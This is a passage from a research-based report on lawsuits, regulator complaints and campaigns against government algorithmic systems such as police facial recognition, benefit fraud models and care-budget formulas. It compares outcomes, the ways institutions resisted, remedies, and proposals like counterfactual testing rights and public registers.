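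| Face matching, Hyderabad | In use | S. Q. Masood | No law allows it; no ruling reported | The laws police rely on | Still in use |
| Face matching, Delhi | In use | A student leader and a member of parliament | No law allows it; no ruling reported | 2,873 matches, some apparently wrong | Still in use and expanding |
| Care budgets, Idaho | In use | People with disabilities | No fair procedure; won | The formula and its discarded data | State agreed to replace it |
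| Care hours, Arkansas | In use | People who lost care | State gave no proper notice; won | Miscounted medical conditions | Court struck it down |
| Teacher scores, Houston | In use | Teachers | No fair procedure; settled | Teachers could not check their scores | District reportedly stopped using them for personnel decisions |
| Childcare model, Netherlands | In use | Nobody directly | Regulator found the nationality indicator discriminatory | Eight scorecards | Office had already dropped the indicator |

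### Why counts of cancelled systems give no success rate

Eighteen well-known cases are too few to work out how often legal challenges succeed. Larger collections have a similar problem. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab found the systems in 2020 by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents. They recorded every factor that had influenced each decision, so one system could count under several factors.

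Doubts about whether the system worked were a factor in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical media coverage in 24 and legal action in 19. The last figure overstates the role of lawsuits, because nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. One more was a state's case against its contractor, IBM, and one was a complaint by an information commissioner, which leaves at most eight other lawsuits.

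Public bodies stopped 31 of the 61 systems only after putting them into use. (Officials also doubted the effectiveness of 31 systems, but the two groups are not the same, though they presumably overlap.) Another 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers counted as pre-emptive, although some of the police forces involved may already have tried Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. Excluding those 18, nearly three-quarters of the systems had been in use.

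Redden and colleagues looked only for systems that had stopped, so a case like the London one, which the police won, could never appear on their list. Without knowing how many lawsuits failed, we can't work out a success rate. If eight lawsuits each helped to end a system, the success rate would be 80 percent out of ten lawsuits but 4 percent out of 200.

The figures on timing may also undercount systems dropped during development, because officials who abandon an idea early leave little for journalists to find. That may be why only three of the 61 systems ended at that stage.

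### How institutions respond

A newer study, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), also covers challenges that failed. The team searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit" and "petition", and added cases from earlier research and the news. From 87 candidates they kept 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half. Some cases are disputes with private companies, such as a claim over Air Canada's chatbot, so not all the lessons apply to governments.

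The researchers identified five factors that shaped the results. Challengers did better when they could trace a clear harm to someone's decision, when they formed a visible coalition, and when the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. They also needed a court or regulator that could enforce the result, and they needed to present the problem in a way that connected individual cases to a wider pattern. Strength in one factor did not make up for weakness in another. The factors fit the exam algorithm well, since the harm was obvious and ministers already had the teachers' grades. But the factors come from the same 43 cases they are meant to explain, and the researchers have not tested whether the factors predict the outcomes of new cases.

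They also found six ways in which institutions resisted. All six have parallels in the cases above.

| Response | Example from Pi and colleagues | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, a software company, said employers made the hiring decisions | The French region said it had only supplied equipment |
| Denying or playing down harm | New York police denied any institutional relationship with Clearview AI | India's crime records bureau denied any threat of discrimination |
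| Restricting who can complain, or where | Arkansas said patients had to use administrative appeals first | Hesse said complainants should have gone to lower courts first |
| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the exam algorithm "robust" | Delhi police credit facial recognition with solving crimes |
| Keeping the system secret | Idaho called its formula a trade secret | The Dutch state withheld SyRI's risk model |
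| Conceding a little, or delaying | Arkansas adjusted individual cases but resisted changing the system | The Home Office dropped its visa tool but later sorted by nationality again |

Some of these responses may be justified. The Dutch judges, for example, accepted much of the state's case for fighting fraud with data. The list is most useful to challengers as a guide to the replies to expect.

### Missing rules win more often than proven harm

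Judges ruled on the lawfulness of nine of the systems in the first table, and the challengers won eight times. In six of the eight, the main fault was in the legal rules or in how officials had adopted the system. The Hamburg and Hesse laws set too low a threshold for analysing data. The French region had no power to run its trial, and Arkansas had not given the public proper notice. South Wales Police had not made clear whom officers could look for or where. The SyRI law let officials use a secret model without enough independent checks. The other two challenges succeeded because Baltimore had no warrant and Idaho's procedure was unfair.

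No judge in these cases struck down a system because it was biased or made too many mistakes. Bridges came closest, but he won because the police had not checked for bias, and he did not have to show that there was any. The Dutch judges said only that they could not rule out discrimination by SyRI.

Regulators went further than judges. The French data protection regulator called the school gates disproportionate, and its Dutch counterpart found that the childcare model discriminated. The Dutch regulator could demand the scorecards, while a court depends largely on the evidence the two sides give it. A campaign group that suspects bias but cannot prove it may therefore do better to complain to a regulator first.

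Proportionality is harder to classify. The German and Dutch judges weighed intrusion against benefit, but looked mainly at what the law allowed and what safeguards it contained. Arguments about actual results did badly. The English judges thought the cameras' effect on Bridges was negligible, and the Dutch judges were not persuaded by evidence that SyRI had found nothing. Thompson and Carlo did not argue proportionality.

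Challengers therefore won six of the seven cases in which missing or inadequate rules were the main issue, counting Hamburg and Hesse separately. They can prove this fault from documents, which is also why they choose to argue it. Pi and colleagues similarly advise campaigners to argue about fair procedure and avoid a purely technical dispute, where the institution knows more.

The disadvantage is that a public body can correct the fault and carry on. Hesse passed a new law, South Wales Police wrote new policies, and London's police won because they already had detailed rules. If a court ruled that a system was inherently discriminatory, the problem would be harder to fix with a new document, but no judge in these cases ruled that way.

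### Whether an earlier challenge gets a stronger remedy

The Indian government withdrew two of the three tenders that people challenged. Courts cancelled the unused power in Hamburg and the school pilot that had not begun. Bridges, who sued during a pilot, got only a declaration, and Hesse's police could keep using their software under conditions. These results suggest that challenges achieve more when they are brought early.

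But some cases don't fit. SyRI had been law for six years when judges disapplied it. They could easily do so without a transition period because no project was running. Ministers abandoned the exam algorithm after students had received their results. The Baltimore claimants sued before the first flight, but the judge refused an injunction and the planes flew for the full six months.

The likely remedy depends more on how much the public body relies on the system than on when the challenge is brought. Reliance usually grows with use, so the stage of deployment is still a rough guide. Police in Hyderabad and Delhi were already using facial recognition when people sued, and reportedly neither force has had to stop.

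Pi and colleagues are less hopeful about early challenges. They found that campaigns stalled when the harm had not yet happened and the demand threatened something the institution cared about. Their examples are facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, Google employees' protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They suggest that campaigners in this position first gather evidence, for instance through coordinated requests for government records.

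Unlike the European victories, the Google protest and the open letter were not lawsuits. Hamburg had not even bought the software that its law allowed, and German and French law let people challenge a decision before anyone had suffered from it. Gathering evidence first makes sense in the United States, where a federal court will want proof of an injury. In Germany, waiting to do so could be a mistake, because people must file a constitutional complaint against a statute within a year of the law taking effect.

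### What it takes to prepare a claim

Gathering evidence is slow. In *Climbing a Wall*, Palmiotto and Ozkul studied five challenges to technology that Germany, Greece and the UK used on migrants and asylum seekers. They interviewed a lawyer, an academic and a journalist who had worked on the cases. The sample is small and includes no government officials, but the interviewees described specific obstacles.

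Lucie Audibert, a lawyer at the campaign group Privacy International, said that each of its information requests to the Home Office in recent years had taken about a year or more to resolve, and that some were refused. A group that waits for an answer before suing will usually miss the three-month limit for a judicial review. Anna Biselli, a journalist and computer scientist, asked the German migration office for its impact assessments of software that analyses asylum seekers' phones. The office refused after a long wait, and her team missed the deadline to challenge the refusal because of organisational problems.

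The groups also had to find out for themselves how the technology worked. The Home Office was tracking some migrants with GPS ankle tags, so Privacy International's technologists bought tags on the open market and wore them for months to see what errors they made. Its staff also checked one client's location records with him, point by point, and found errors. Nobody could have done this second check before the Home Office began using the tags.

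Claimants were also hard to find, because people waiting for an asylum decision are often afraid to speak to a journalist even anonymously. When people did sue over their tags, the Home Office promptly removed them, so several cases never reached court. The removals helped those claimants but avoided a ruling on everyone else's tags. Privacy International instead complained to the data protection regulator, which issued an enforcement notice and a formal warning in March 2024.

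Complaining to a regulator is cheaper than a lawsuit but not necessarily quick. In Greece, the digital rights group Homo Digitalis asked a ministry for the impact assessment of two surveillance systems for asylum camps, and the ministry ignored the request. The group and its partners then complained to the Greek data protection authority, which took more than two years to reach a decision and fined the ministry €175,000.

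Palmiotto and Ozkul do not estimate the cost in money. The SyRI coalition's grant of €60,990 gives some idea of it, although the coalition's members also did much of the research themselves.

### Letters, sworn statements and judgments

A legal notice is the cheapest way to get an official explanation, but the least reliable, as the Indian notices showed. A letter before claim is more likely to get an answer, because ignoring one can cost an English public body money.

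An affidavit is harder to take back, and others can check it, as journalists did in Delhi. But officials choose what to put in it, and the Hyderabad commissioner left out how his officers decide who looks suspicious.

Judgments are the fullest source because each side has had a chance to dispute the other's facts. The public knows how many alerts were false in South Wales, how often Hesse's police used their software and how London's force scores its hotspots mainly because judges recorded these details. But rulings take time, and Bridges and the SyRI coalition both waited about 22 months for theirs. Judges can also leave out useful material. The London judges refused an expert's estimate of how much of the city the police could scan, and the Hague court refused to order the state to hand over its risk models.

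A case that ends early, like the one about the visa tool, usually produces less information. Some of the most revealing facts came from outside the court process, such as the auditors' findings in Baltimore and the formula that Ofqual published.

All these sources reveal more about systems that are already running, as the difference between Hesse and Hamburg shows.

### A right to test the software

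Some researchers think people should not have to go to court to get evidence. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in fields such as hiring, housing, benefits and criminal justice. Of the 120 finished cases, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least some evidence about how the system worked, and one of the 11 in which they had none. How well the organisation had explained its decision made almost no difference.

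Stewart warns that this does not prove that evidence wins cases, because lawyers turn down claims they cannot support and people drop claims when the evidence disappoints them. Stewart's method also tended to place strong claims in the group with evidence. In borderline cases, challengers counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claim stayed general. The group without evidence is also small, and its reported size varies between 11 and 13 within the paper.

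The coalition in the SyRI case won without ever seeing the risk model. The judges treated the secrecy as a fault in the law. If more courts did the same, challengers would need less evidence, and governments would have more reason to release the evidence they hold.

Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation", a right to test a system after it has contributed to a decision against you. You would have 30 days to ask for access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of your own details to the same version of the model to see whether the result changed. In his example, an AI hiring tool gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but would not have to reveal its code.

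Such a test could have exposed the nationality indicator in the Dutch childcare model. A parent who changed "not Dutch" to "Dutch" would have seen the risk score fall, but would first have needed to know that the score existed. Stewart would also allow only licensed representatives or similar intermediaries to test fraud detection systems, because fraudsters could otherwise learn how to evade detection.

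The right would not help anyone before a system launches, because it applies only after a decision against a particular person. It would also do little for someone walking past a police camera, who has submitted no details to change. A version that worked before launch would have to let a regulator or an approved group test the software with invented cases. For facial recognition, this could mean a trial with volunteers, which the Court of Appeal's reasoning in the South Wales case already encourages.

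### What a plan cannot show

A tender, statute or contract can show that officials lack a legal power or have omitted a safeguard, but it reveals much less about what will happen when staff use the system on the public.

Error rates are the clearest example. Nobody could have worked out the 72 percent error rate in South Wales from the contract. Laboratory tests can overstate errors. London's cameras produced far fewer false alerts than the tests implied, so a judge who relied on the tests would have been too harsh on the system.

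Staff behaviour is just as hard to predict. The pressure on visa officials to follow the tool's ratings, for example, came largely from how managers checked their work. Even a challenge to a running system can miss such behaviour if it concerns only the written policy. In London, the claimants pointed to two watchlists of identical size as a sign that police had reused one list in different places. The judges accepted that this might have happened but set it aside because it concerned how officers applied the policy (Page, 2026, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*).

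Public bodies also change systems after a court has approved them. According to the High Court of Justice's official summary of its April ruling, *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the judges did not accept that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since Bridges's case. Two months later, the police announced that they would install dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year, which the commissioner said would scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). Under the policy that the judges reviewed, police had taken eight months to scan about 1.7 million people. At 200,000 faces a day, the new cameras would do that in nine days. The commissioner also plans more AI analysis of CCTV footage, according to SC Media.

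Software updates can be even less visible, as with the indicators that the Dutch benefits office kept adding and removing. The German approach of judging a law by the worst it allows also covers future updates, but only if a law governs the system, and a parliament can still amend that law.

Function creep is hard to challenge for similar reasons. Delhi's police, for example, first used facial recognition to find missing children and later used it on protesters. The practical answer is to ask the court or parliament for a closed list of permitted purposes, so that each new use needs a public decision.

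People cannot bring early challenges against secret systems, such as Baltimore's first surveillance flights and the Dutch childcare model. Redden and colleagues found that the media were often the first to reveal that a system was being tested or used. Denials also make early challenges harder. New York's police said they had no institutional relationship with Clearview AI, but reporters later showed that they did.

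Finally, courts can accept a practice that does serious harm, as Dutch judges did for years with the all-or-nothing benefit recoveries. Judges also tend to consider one system at a time. Redden and colleagues point out that a poor family may face automated checks from several public services at once, while a richer family faces none. Each check could pass a legal test even if the combined burden were heavy.

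### Checks that continue after the launch

Some of these gaps are narrower where officials must write a data protection impact assessment before they use a system. But the GDPR does not require them to publish it, and the assessment can be poor, as South Wales Police's was. Palmiotto and Ozkul want public authorities to release these documents, which would spare campaigners some of the year-long waits.

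Redden and colleagues would go further and require officials to explain how they have dealt with the failures of similar systems elsewhere. Fraud detection systems in Australia and Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money and left them to prove their innocence. The Australian system ran for nearly four years. Under this rule, an agency buying comparable software would have to say what it was doing differently. This would be especially useful at the tender stage, when a judge has no results from the new system but may have many from an older one.

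Public registers would help reveal secret systems if agencies had to fill them in honestly. Redden and colleagues mention registers in Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York, and some advocates want entries to cover data, variables and audit results.

Someone outside the agency needs to monitor a system's errors and updates. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited independent researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a crime prediction system, during a trial, and their review influenced the state's decision not to adopt it. Critical reviews by government bodies were a factor in 12 of the 61 cancellations. Such reviews work best when the reviewer can see the software and publish the results. Baltimore's auditors could see the software and publish their results, but they could not stop the flights.

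The last safeguard is the chance to sue again. In England, a new policy is a new decision that people can challenge, as Thompson and Carlo did, and Hesse's new law led to a new complaint. If an agency can change a threshold or a model without announcing it, challengers have no such opportunity.

Claimants who win may still have to go back to court. Pi and colleagues found that Idaho had still not fully replaced its care budget formula in 2026, 14 years after people first sued. They advise campaigners to treat enforcement as a separate stage and plan for it before they win. The Baltimore claimants did this well by getting a settlement that the court can enforce.
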